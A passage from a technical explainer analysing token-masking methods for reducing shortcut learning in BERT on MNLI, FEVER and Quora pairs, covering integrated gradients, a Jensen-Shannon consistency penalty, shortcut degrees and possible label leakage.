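$L_{\text{PoE}}$ is the product-of-experts loss, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hyperparameters. When both models rely on the same tokens, $\rho$ is near 1 and the sample is trained mainly with the product-of-experts loss. When they rely on different tokens and the combined prediction is correct, the sample is trained mainly with cross-entropy and keeps its influence. If the combined prediction gives the correct label almost no probability, the exponent is close to zero and $\rho^{*}$ is close to 1, so the product-of-experts loss applies regardless of which tokens the models rely on.

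The table gives averages over six runs, with standard deviations for the OOD sets. "Fixed mixture" means product of experts plus a constant share of ordinary loss, without attributions. Both mixtures use TinyBERT as the bias-only model for MNLI and a claim-only BERT for FEVER.

| Training method | MNLI, matched | HANS | FEVER development set | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 85.2 | 56.5 ± 1.4 |
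| Fixed mixture | 83.3 | 66.6 ± 0.7 | 86.1 | 65.2 ± 2.3 |
| Mixture set by attributions | 82.8 | 68.1 ± 0.7 | 85.5 | 67.0 ± 2.0 |

Attributions added 1.5 points on HANS and 1.8 on FEVER-Symmetric, but lowered scores by about half a point on each in-distribution set. The gain on FEVER-Symmetric is smaller than the variation between runs. The fixed mixture already gave most of the improvement over ordinary training. The results are consistent with the claim that down-weighting wastes some useful samples, but they suggest that this reduces accuracy only slightly.

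### From samples to words

Modarressi and colleagues use attributions, but they still weight each sample as a whole. The bamboo pair contains both a shortcut (the word "not") and genuine evidence (the relation between selling sticks and taking money). Giving the pair a weight of 0.2 weakens what BERT learns from both.

Ghaddar and colleagues reweight samples and also add random noise to the vectors inside BERT, with the most noise at the tokens their bias-only classifier attends to most. Compared with reweighting alone, adding the noise raised BERT's score from 68.6% to 71.2% on HANS and from 42.4% to 46.5% on PAWS.

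In 2019, Clark and colleagues observed that their methods effectively shrink the training data, because the main model has little need to solve samples that the bias-only model can handle. They wrote that an ideal method would block the shortcut and still make the main model solve those samples by other means. They expected this to require closer control over how the model handles each sample. Token masking is an attempt at such a method. It hides the suspect words and keeps the rest of the sample in training.

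## How does hard masking work?

Hard masking hides a few words in every training sample and penalizes BERT if its prediction changes as a result. In DBR, these are the three tokens that most influence a BERT trained in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues released the paper in February 2025, and *SIGKDD Explorations* accepted it. They first describe the hard version, which has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of BERT, the "identification model", on the task in the ordinary way.
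2. For every training sample, score how much each token contributes to this model's probability for the correct label.
3. Replace the three highest-scoring tokens with the MASK token, and keep both the original and the masked text.
4. Train the main model with a loss that has two parts: cross-entropy on the original text, and a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the two texts.

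The first three steps happen once, so a sample has the same masked text in every epoch. Unlike most methods in the previous section, hard masking needs no bias-only model, because it doesn't distinguish shortcut samples from other samples. At test time the main model receives unmasked text.

### Scoring tokens with integrated gradients

The scores in step 2 come from gradients. The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input number measures how fast the output changes as that number changes. A large gradient suggests that the input matters, but an input with a small gradient can matter too. For example, if an output equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, even though setting the input to zero would reduce the output to zero. A classifier's output probably flattens in a similar way after many epochs of training, when its probability for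 the correct label is close to 100% on most training samples and can hardly rise further.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this example to motivate integrated gradients. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the real input. It then multiplies the average by the distance between the two. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

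For text, the input $x$ is the list of word vectors. If $x'$ is the baseline and $f_y$ is the identification model's probability for the correct label, the formula is

$$g = (x - x')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x f_y\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of steps along the path and the multiplication is number by number. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. Li and colleagues don't give their number of steps. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, an earlier paper that shares an author with DBR, used 50.

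The result $g$ still has 768 numbers for each token. DBR reduces them to a single score, the length of the token's vector (its L2 norm):

$$a_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_{ij}^2}$$

This step discards some information. The numbers in $g$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness, but the norms don't. For example, a token with the two values 0.3 and −0.3 contributes nothing to the sum, but its norm is 0.42.

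The norm also has no sign, so a token that counts against the correct label can rank as high as one that supports it. This can be useful in a sentence like "The woman is not alone", where "not" points to the wrong label. The norm can rank "not" at the top, whereas a ranking by signed contributions would probably put it near the bottom.

### The baseline

DBR's baseline sets every word vector to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They acknowledge that this baseline doesn't correspond to any valid text.

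Enguehard (2023) objects in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that a zero vector could lie close to the vector of a meaningful word. Enguehard argues that the MASK token is safer because pre-training has taught the model to treat it as a stand-in for any word. In tests on film reviews, integrated gradients identified influential words much better with MASK as the baseline than with the usual padding token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a MASK baseline for the same reason, in a model trained to predict masked tokens.

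Enguehard also objects that integrated gradients move all the words from the baseline to their actual embeddings at once, so the intermediate points may resemble sentences with a different meaning. Moving one word at a time and leaving the others intact gave better results for BERT on all three review datasets, but it multiplies the computation by the number of words.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether attribution methods could find known shortcuts. They planted artificial tokens in sentiment and toxicity data so that the tokens determined the label, and checked that BERT had learned to use them. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the planted tokens made up between 29% and 59% of the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients with a zero baseline. For the norm of the plain gradient, which takes much less compute, the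 share was between 87% and 100%.

DBR's method falls between these two. Bastings and colleagues summed the integrated gradients values for each token, while DBR takes their norm. This choice can greatly affect the scores. For plain gradients, averaging the values instead of taking their norm cut the scores to between 34% and 46%. The poor result for integrated gradients therefore doesn't directly apply to DBR, but it is a reason not to assume that DBR chooses the right tokens.

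DBR also uses mismatched baselines. It scores a token's importance relative to a zero vector, but then replaces the token with MASK. A token can matter more relative to one baseline than to the other.

### Masking the top three

Suppose the three highest-scoring tokens in the bamboo pair are "not", "selling" and "money" (an invented choice). The masked text would be:

- Premise: "A woman ____ bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."
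- Hypothesis: "A woman is ____ taking ____ for any of her sticks."

Hard masking removes the shortcut in this example, but it also removes two words that a careful reader would need. It always masks three tokens, so a sample with one shortcut token also loses two others, and a sample with five shortcut tokens keeps two of them. The share of the text that is masked depends on its length. It is about one token in nine here, but nearly one in four in Li and colleagues' illustration, which pairs "well it's been very interesting" with "It has been very intriguing." Masking "interesting", "intriguing" and the second "very" leaves text that no longer shows how the two sentences are related.

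The example also shows that the method masks positions, not words, since the first "very" stays visible. This can leave part of a shortcut in place. BERT's vocabulary splits "didn't" into "didn", an apostrophe and "t", so hiding the whole word would use all three masks. If only "didn" is masked, the apostrophe and "t" still indicate the negation. Even a fully masked word may be easy for BERT to guess, because it learned to fill in masked tokens during pre-training.

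Word overlap is harder to mask because it involves both sentences, while attribution scores apply to single tokens. Masking a shared word in one sentence reduces the overlap by only that word.

### The Jensen-Shannon penalty

In step 4 the main model reads both texts and produces two sets of label probabilities, $p$ for the original and $q$ for the masked version. The consistency penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

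$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{m_k}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each prediction with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two predictions is zero when they are identical and has a maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.69. It is also symmetric, so the order of the predictions doesn't matter. KL divergence is neither bounded nor symmetric. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) explains, in another setting, that KL divergence goes to infinity as one distribution's probability for an outcome approaches zero while the other's does not. With KL divergence, a single extreme prediction could therefore dominate a training step.

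Suppose the main model gives contradiction, neutral and entailment probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the original bamboo pair, and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for the masked pair. The correct label is contradiction.

| Label | Original $p$ | Masked $q$ | Average $m$ | $p\log(p/m)$ | $q\log(q/m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.226 | −0.168 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 | −0.063 | 0.162 |
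| Entailment | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | −0.046 | 0.094 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.118 | 0.087 |

In natural logarithms, the divergence is the mean of 0.118 and 0.087, or about 0.103. The total loss for a sample is

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Li and colleagues use 1.5 for MNLI and the Quora pairs, and 3 for FEVER. The cross-entropy part of the loss is $-\log 0.90 = 0.105$. With a weight of 1.5 the penalty adds 0.154, for a total of 0.259, so more than half of the loss comes from the disagreement between the two predictions.

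Because the divergence has an upper limit, the penalty cannot exceed about 1.04 with a weight of 1.5 or 2.08 with a weight of 3. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and it exceeds the maximum penalty when the model gives the correct label a probability of less than 35% on the original text (or 12.5% with the higher weight).

### How the penalty changes training

The penalty changes both predictions, because the same network produces them and nothing in the loss holds either one fixed. As in the previous section, the effect is easiest to see in how strongly each part of the loss pushes the score for the correct label up or down. These are the pushes for the bamboo pair:

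| Part of the loss | Push on the original text | Push on the masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.10 | none |
| Penalty with weight 1.5 | −0.09 | +0.16 |
| Penalty with weight 3 | −0.18 | +0.32 |

On the original text, the penalty with weight 1.5 almost cancels the cross-entropy, so higher confidence in a sample barely lowers the loss while that confidence depends on the three hidden tokens. With weight 3, the combined loss pushes that confidence down. On the masked text, giving contradiction a higher probability lowers the loss, and the model can only do this by using the remaining words.

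The model can therefore reduce its loss in two ways. It can learn to predict the label from the remaining words, which brings the masked prediction up to 90% and removes the penalty. If the remaining words don't contain enough information, it can instead become less confident on the original text. Cross-entropy limits this drop in confidence, since a model that always gave three labels equal probability would have no penalty but a cross-entropy of 1.10 on every sample.

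The penalty has the opposite effect when a shortcut misleads the model. Suppose hiding "not" in "The woman is not alone" raises the model's probability for the correct label, entailment, from 20% to 50%, lowers contradiction from 50% to 20%, and leaves neutral at 30%. With a weight of 1.5, the penalty then pushes entailment up by 0.09 on the original text, in addition to the 0.80 from cross-entropy.

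However, the penalty does not depend on the correct label, so it is zero whenever the two predictions agree, even if both are wrong. It also does not discourage reliance on a shortcut outside the top three tokens, because that shortcut is present in both texts and affects both predictions.

### Settings and cost

The identification model and the main model are both uncased BERT-base, which ignores capitalization. Li and colleagues train each on the whole training set for 12 epochs with a learning rate of 0.00002, using a batch size of 32 for the identification model and 18 for the main model. Twelve epochs is long for data of this size. Du and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and FEVER for 6 epochs, which was enough for all their models to converge.

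The method takes several times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. It trains two full models, and the main model processes each sample twice. It also computes attributions, which at 50 steps per sample take nearly 20 million gradient calculations for MNLI's 392,702 training samples, about four times as many as 12 epochs of ordinary training. Du and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating gradients only for the layers they had added on top of BERT.

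### How this differs from training on masked text

DBR keeps the original text of every sample in the cross-entropy loss at full weight, and uses the masked text only in the penalty. Reweighting, by contrast, left the bamboo pair with only 20% of its loss. A simpler method than DBR would mask the suspect tokens and train on the masked text with the original labels.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding*, use a loss that includes both ideas. Their method, called cutoff, erases random parts of the input to make models more robust in general, without looking for shortcuts. With one erased copy $\tilde x$ of each sample, the loss is

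$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x,y) + \alpha\,L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde x,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

DBR leaves out the middle term, which trains the model to predict the original label from the erased text. This assumes that the label still holds, which is usually reasonable when the erased words are random. When Shen and colleagues varied how many tokens they erased, 15% worked best. They suggest that heavier erasure helped less because the label no longer always fitted the text.

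DBR removes the most influential tokens, so it is much less safe to assume that the masked text still supports the label. In the bamboo example, cross-entropy on the masked text would push the contradiction score up by 0.50 and keep pushing until the probability was close to 100%. The penalty pushes it up by 0.16 and stops once the two predictions agree, so DBR does less harm when the masked text no longer supports the label.

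In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the consistency penalty made little difference to ordinary accuracy. RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, scored 88.21% on MNLI with erased text but no penalty, 88.36% with a penalty weight of 1, and 88.12% with a weight of 3. They didn't test whether the penalty reduced reliance on shortcuts.

### Two objections to hard masking

Li and colleagues raise two objections to their own hard version. The first is that the top three tokens may not be shortcuts, because integrated gradients measure influence, which genuine tokens should also have. In the review "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", hard masking might hide "excellent", the word that best justifies a positive label. The penalty would then train the model to give the same answer without that word, and so to rely less on the evidence it should use.

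The other objection is that masking can change what a text means, even when the method picks a real shortcut. If "not" is the only hidden word in the bamboo pair, the hypothesis reads "A woman is ____ taking money for any of her sticks." The missing word could be "not" or "now", which give opposite meanings. A perfect reader would be sure of contradiction for the full text and unsure for the masked one. If that reader split the probability evenly between contradiction and entailment, the divergence would be 0.22, and the loss would add a penalty of 0.32 at weight 1.5, even though the reader had understood both texts correctly.

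Hard masking hides three tokens even in samples that contain no shortcut. The damage is easiest to avoid in these samples because masking has nothing useful to remove, and Li and colleagues developed soft masking to try to avoid it.

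## How does soft masking decide which samples to mask?

Soft masking hides the same three tokens as hard masking and uses the same penalty, but it masks each sample with a probability equal to the sample's shortcut degree. Li and colleagues reason that if a sample contains a strong shortcut, a very simple model should be able to predict the label from those three tokens alone. They train such a model and convert its confidence on each sample into the shortcut degree.

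### From three tokens to a shortcut degree

DBR's bias-only model receives only the three tokens with the highest attribution, each as a vector of 768 numbers from BERT, for a total of 2,304 numbers. One layer of 100 units turns these into a probability for each label. The model has about 230,000 parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million, and it trains for one epoch on a small part of the data. With 2,000 samples and a batch size of 18, that is about 110 updates.

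DBR then calculates the variance of the label probabilities $b_k$. With $K$ labels, their mean is always $1/K$:

$$v = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(b_k-\frac1K\right)^2$$

The variance is zero when all labels get the same probability. With three labels it reaches its maximum, 1/3, when one label gets all of it. Li and colleagues use it because they take overconfidence as a sign of bias. Finally, DBR rescales the variances within each batch, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

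$$d_i = \frac{v_i-\min_j v_j}{\max_j v_j-\min_j v_j}$$

The result $d_i$ is the shortcut degree of sample $i$. In an invented batch of four samples, the bias-only model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for the first sample. The squared distances from 1/3 are 0.418, 0.105 and 0.105, and half their sum is 0.314. The table shows the same calculation for the other three samples, and the degrees after two changes to the batch.

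| Bias-only probabilities | Variance | Degree in the original batch | Degree if (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) replaces the last sample | Degree if (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) replaces the first sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.314 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not in batch |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.103 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.00 | not in batch | 0.00 |

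Replacing one sample in a batch changes the degrees of other samples, even though their text and predictions stay the same. DBR masks the third sample about a third of the time in the original batch, never in the next one, and 41% of the time in the last. If the other samples in a batch all had top probabilities of 95% or more, even the sample with a top probability of 90% would have a degree of zero.

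A real batch has 18 samples, so its highest and lowest variances change less from batch to batch than those of a batch of four. But unless all its variances are equal, every batch has a sample with degree 1 and another with degree 0. MNLI's training set fills about 21,800 batches, so DBR always masks at least that many samples and never masks at least that many others, whatever they contain. Dividing each variance by 1/3, the largest value it can take, would avoid this. The four samples would then get degrees of 0.94, 0.72, 0.31 and 0.02 in any batch.

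Li and colleagues' pseudocode calculates all the degrees before the main model starts training. This suggests that a sample keeps the degree from its first grouping, and only the decision to mask it changes from epoch to epoch. Over 12 epochs, DBR would then mask the second sample of the original batch about nine times and the third about four times.

### One draw per sample or one per token

Soft masking decides with a Bernoulli draw, which is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability $d$. Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they draw once per sample or once per token. They first write that the draw decides whether to mask the top tokens in a sample, which suggests a single draw for all three, but in the next sentence they write that it decides for each token. Their formula has one draw and doesn't settle the question.

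Both readings hide the same number of tokens on average, but they produce different texts:

| Tokens hidden | Degree 0.76, one draw per sample | Degree 0.76, one draw per token | Degree 0.32, one draw per sample | Degree 0.32, one draw per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1% | 68% | 31% |
| One | 0% | 13% | 0% | 44% |
| Two | 0% | 42% | 0% | 21% |
| Three | 76% | 44% | 32% | 3% |

If soft masking makes one draw per sample, the main model sees either the original text or one fixed masked version. Drawing separately for each token gives eight possible versions, including the original, which fits better with Li and colleagues' remark that soft masking generates different masked examples in each epoch. Per-token draws would also be gentler, sometimes hiding "not" in the bamboo pair but leaving "selling" and "money" in place.

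### Soft masking as a weighted penalty

If there is one draw per sample, soft masking has a simple relation to hard masking. Let $p$ be the main model's prediction for the original text and $q$ its prediction for the text with all three tokens masked. With probability $d$, the penalty compares $p$ with $q$. Otherwise the second text is the same as the first, and the penalty compares $p$ with itself. Ignoring dropout (which is discussed below), the average loss over many draws is

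$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -\log p_y+\lambda\big(d\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)+(1-d)\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,p)\big)$$

The divergence of a prediction from itself is zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -\log p_y+\lambda d\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

This is the hard-masking loss with the penalty weight multiplied by the shortcut degree. With a weight of 1.5, the four samples in the original batch have effective weights of 1.5, 1.15, 0.48 and 0. In the previous section, hard masking added a penalty of 0.154 to the loss of the bamboo pair. Because the pair has a degree of 0.76, soft masking would add 0.154 in some epochs and nothing in others, averaging 0.118.

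On this reading, when soft masking masks a sample, it masks the same tokens as hard masking and does the same damage, if any, to the meaning. Its only possible advantage is in how it distributes the penalty across samples. It also makes the penalty weaker overall, because no degree exceeds 1. The average degree in the example is 0.52, so soft masking with a weight of 1.5 applies about as much penalty as hard masking with a weight of 0.78. Comparing the two methods at the same nominal weight therefore changes both which samples receive the penalty and how strong it is on average.

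With one draw per token, the average covers every subset $A$ of the three tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -\log p_y+\lambda\sum_{A} d^{|A|}(1-d)^{3-|A|}\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q_A)$$

Here $q_A$ is the prediction when only the tokens in $A$ are hidden. This is no longer a multiple of the hard-masking penalty, because hiding one token can change the prediction a lot or not at all.

Even with one draw per sample, two methods with the same average loss can train differently. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares a related pair of methods, choosing samples at random in the right proportions and using fixed weights to correct the wrong proportions. Both give the same average gradient, but the variance differs. In one of the paper's toy problems, training with fixed weights started near the better of two solutions and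 moved to the worse one within a few steps, while training with random selection stayed at the better one.

Using DBR's shortcut degrees as fixed weights would probably give steadier updates than random masking, because the degrees can only shrink the penalty. In that toy problem, the fixed weights made the updates unstable because they multiplied the loss of a rare group by six. Fixed weights in DBR would still require a prediction for the masked text of every sample with a degree above zero, whereas random masking could skip this second prediction whenever it left the text unchanged.

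The derivation also ignores dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network during training. BERT is normally fine-tuned with dropout on, so two runs on the same text give slightly different predictions. If DBR runs the network twice on an unmasked sample, the penalty isn't zero, and it trains the model to give consistent predictions despite dropout.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, use this kind of penalty on purpose. They run every sample through the network twice, with no masking, and penalize the difference between the predictions. This raised BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI from 83.8% to 85.5%, and on the Quora pairs from 91.0% to 91.4%. Unlike DBR's, their loss uses a symmetric form of KL divergence and applies cross-entropy to both predictions. But the result suggests that soft masking could improve ordinary accuracy through its unmasked samples, even if the shortcut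 degree were useless.

### What the variance measures

The variance doesn't depend on the correct label. Suppose the bias-only model assigns contradiction a probability of 90% because of the word "not" in "The woman is not alone", although the premise entails the sentence. The variance is 0.241, the same as if contradiction were correct. In the original batch above, DBR would mask this sample 76% of the time.

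Other measures score such a sample differently. *IBADR* (2023), which generates new training samples with weaker shortcuts, defines the "bias degree" as the probability that a shallow model assigns to the correct label. If the correct label here, entailment, gets 5%, the bias degree is 0.05. Reweighting uses the same probability to reduce a sample's influence, so this sample would keep nearly all of its influence.

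The shortcut degree is best understood as a measure of how strongly three tokens suggest some label, right or wrong. Ignoring the correct label would be a serious mistake in a reweighting method, because it would remove most of the influence of the samples on which the shortcut fails. It does less harm in DBR, which always keeps the cross-entropy loss at full weight. As the previous section showed, hiding a misleading "not" can even push the main model towards the correct label.

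A more serious problem is that genuine tokens can suggest a label as strongly as shortcut tokens do. Li and colleagues introduced soft masking partly because hard masking might hide "excellent" in a positive film review. But a bias-only model that receives "excellent" should confidently predict a positive label. The variance would then be high, and soft masking would hide the word in most epochs. Soft masking therefore protects genuine evidence only when it is spread over many words, because then no three of them are enough for a confident prediction.

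The variance can also be too low to reveal a shortcut that only rules out a label. If three tokens exclude entailment but leave neutral and contradiction at 50% each, the variance is 0.083, a quarter of the maximum.

Du and colleagues used more evidence in an earlier shortcut degree. They combined two scores:

- The first is 1 if either of the two words with the highest attribution is among the 5% most strongly associated with a label in the training data, and 0 otherwise.
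- The other compares BERT's attributions after one epoch with those at the end of training, on the theory that BERT learns shortcuts first. It is high if the same words matter at both points, and 0 if the predicted label has changed.

This measure can also mistake a genuine word for a shortcut, but it doesn't treat confidence alone as proof.

The bias-only model's confidence can also easily be wrong, and overconfidence distorts the variance. If the model gives 95% to a label that should get 80%, and splits the rest evenly, the variance rises from 0.163 to 0.285. Rescaling within the batch cancels some of this error if the model is overconfident on every sample, but not if it is overconfident on only some of them. Xiong and colleagues proved that poor calibration harms debiasing, but their proof doesn't cover DBR.

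### An accuracy of 97% from three words

Li and colleagues tested the bias-only model on 10,000 samples from the MNLI training set that it hadn't seen. After training on 2,000 samples, it predicted 97.25% of the labels correctly. For FEVER, it predicted 95.68% correctly after training on 3,000 samples. They conclude that the model "effectively quantifies the degree of shortcuts".

The bias-only model's accuracy is too high for that explanation. Given both full sentences, BERT-base scores only 84.5% on the MNLI development set and TinyBERT 67%, while Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored about 53%. Three words can't contain more information about the label than the sentences they come from, so the bias-only model must be getting information from somewhere else.

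Part of the difference comes from the test data. The bias-only model had not trained on the 10,000 samples, but the identification model that chose the tokens had trained on them for 12 epochs. It therefore probably gets nearly all of their labels right, including many it would have got wrong on new text. This means the 97.25% is not comparable with a development-set score and may partly reflect labels the identification model has memorized.

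### How the choice of words could reveal the label

DBR chooses the three tokens by their attribution to the correct label, so the choice uses the answer that the bias-only model then has to predict. If a different label would have led to different tokens, the chosen tokens carry information about the label. Li and colleagues don't test for this, so what follows is an inference from their procedure and from research on other models.

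Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call the problem label leakage. They proved that when an attribution method uses the true label, the features it selects can predict that label better than the full input does. In their example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the patient has a 55% chance of being readmitted. If the true label is "readmitted", the word "denies" counts against that label, so it gets a low score. Without that word, the text suggests an 80% chance of readmission. They also tested seven attribution methods on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital notes, using a BERT model for the notes. On all three datasets, many of the methods selected features that predicted the true label better than the full input did.

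Their proof relies on signed scores, which drop the evidence against the label. DBR's scores have no sign, so a word like "denies" could still rank near the top. This should reduce the leak, and with only two labels it removes this form of it completely, because the two probabilities always add up to one and anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Each token gets the same score whichever label is correct, so using the true label in the attribution can't affect which three tokens DBR picks for the Quora pairs.

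With three labels, the choice of tokens can give the bias-only model information about the correct label. Suppose "not" moves probability from entailment to contradiction and has no effect on neutral. It then gets a high score if the correct label is entailment or contradiction, and a score of zero if it is neutral. When "not" is among the three tokens, the bias-only model can learn that the label probably isn't neutral, even if the sentences alone don't show this. MNLI and FEVER, the two tasks with reported accuracies for the bias-only model, both have three labels.

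Other experiments show how much information a selection can carry:

- Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained an image classifier that saw only which pixels an attribution method had selected, and not their colours. On a ten-class dataset it reached almost 80% accuracy with a variant of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images.
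- *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes selections of ten tokens from film reviews, made using only the classifier's predicted labels. A second model that saw just those tokens reached 83.7% accuracy, while the original classifier scored 92.5% on the full reviews.
- *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a model trained to select features can sometimes encode the label in its choice of a single feature.

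In the last two cases, the selections were built or trained in a way that encourages leaks. DBR's selections were not, so these results show that selections can leak, but not how much DBR's do.

Information about the rest of the sample may also leak into the bias-only model more directly. The model receives "encoded" vectors for the three tokens, with the hidden size of the BERT encoder, but Li and colleagues don't specify which layer or which copy of BERT produces them. If they come from the last layer of the identification model after it has read the whole sample, they contain information about much more than those three words, because every layer mixes information from all the tokens. In *PoWER-BERT*, Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) tested a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews by predicting from the final vectors of other tokens instead of CLS, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on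 average, from 92.43%.

In that case, the bias-only model could recover the identification model's prediction from the vectors, and that prediction is nearly always right on the identification model's training data. This would explain how a tiny network could reach 97% after about 110 updates. There is no such leak if the vectors come from BERT's input layer or from a BERT given only the three words.

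### What a leak would do to the shortcut degree

If a bias-only model can infer the label from a leak, it will tend to be confident on almost every sample, even those without a shortcut. The variances then cluster near their maximum, and rescaling stretches the small differences between them. For example, suppose the top probabilities in a batch of four are 0.999, 0.998, 0.995 and 0.990, with the rest split evenly between the other labels. The shortcut degrees are then 1, 0.89, 0.55 and 0. DBR would always mask the first sample and never the last, although the bias-only model gives both a top probability of at least 0.99.

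These degrees would mostly reflect how clearly the label leaked. A pair that requires careful reading could get a high degree if its three tokens happened to reveal the label, and a pair with an obvious "not" could get a low one. If the degrees were unrelated to shortcuts, soft masking would amount to hard masking with a weaker penalty, spread over the samples more or less at random. It might still outperform hard masking if hard masking's full penalty were too strong.

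High accuracy doesn't prove that this happens, because a model can be right 97% of the time with only moderate confidence, especially after so little training. Li and colleagues don't report how the variances or the shortcut degrees are distributed. To check directly, researchers could split the training data into parts and choose the tokens in each part with an identification model trained on the others, using its predicted label instead of the true one. The bias-only model would receive only the words themselves, without vectors that contain information about the rest of the sentence. If the bias-only model's accuracy fell from 97% to near TinyBERT's 67%, most of the original figure would have come from leaks.

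## Are the masked words shortcuts or real evidence?

Hard and soft masking both hide the three tokens with the highest attribution scores. Li and colleagues assume these tokens are shortcuts because they reason that a prediction relies heavily on shortcut words. But a good classifier also relies heavily on genuine tokens, the words that bear on the correct label, so a high score alone doesn't distinguish them from shortcuts. In one of their examples, an MNLI premise begins "Sweeney we are flying low", and "Sweeney" gets the highest score. Li and colleagues call it the shortcut word, but they don't show that it predicts any label in MNLI.

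### Two cases where masking hides the evidence

The first case is the film review "The movie I saw last night is so excellent". With "excellent" masked, the other words give no sign of the sentiment, so the main model would reduce the penalty mostly by becoming less confident about the full review. If the review also included "I'd happily watch it again", masking would help somewhat, because the model could learn to use that sentence too.

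In the other case, from inference, the premise is "He slept", the hypothesis is "He did not sleep", and the label is contradiction. With "not" masked, the hypothesis reads "He did ____ sleep", and the missing word could be "indeed", which would make the label entailment. The penalty is still lower when the model gives the masked pair the same prediction as the original.

The model could do this by guessing that the masked word is "not". In MNLI that guess would often be right, since so many contradictions contain a negation. But the model might instead learn a new shortcut, associating "did" with contradiction, which would mislead it on "He did sleep". Nobody has tested whether DBR has this effect.

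"Not" is harder to classify than "excellent". It is the best-known shortcut in MNLI, and it is also what makes this pair a contradiction.

### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain how a word can be both. They describe a word's relation to the label with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another suitable word replaced this one:

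$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(w', c) \neq y \mid Y(w, c) = y\big)$$

Here $w$ is the word, $w'$ is a random other word that fits in its place, $c$ is the rest of the text, and $Y(w, c)$ is the label of the text that contains $w$. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would produce the label $y$:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(w, c) = y \mid Y(w', c) \neq y\big)$$

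Joshi and colleagues call a feature more spurious the less sufficient it is for the label, on average across contexts. This definition covers two very different kinds of word. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient, since any other name would leave the review positive. In the hypothesis "He did not sleep", the word "not" is necessary, because most replacements would change the label. But it isn't sufficient, because adding "not" to other hypotheses can also produce an entailment.

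DBR's penalty trains the model to make the same prediction with and without a word. That is the right goal for "Spielberg", but removing "not" should change even a perfect reader's prediction. The model needs to learn how "not" combines with the rest of the sentence, and masking the word doesn't teach it that.

Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature in RoBERTa-large. The irrelevant feature was "!!", added to the end of MNLI hypotheses, and the necessary one was word overlap. They fine-tuned the model on data in which neither feature predicted the label, then repeatedly removed from its vectors whatever a linear classifier could use to detect each feature. Removing the information about "!!" made no significant difference to accuracy. When overlap became hard to detect, after about 300 rounds, accuracy dropped sharply on the samples they tested, such as non-entailment pairs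 with high overlap. The experiment altered vectors inside the network, whereas DBR hides words in the input, but it shows that a feature can be a known shortcut and still be needed for the task.

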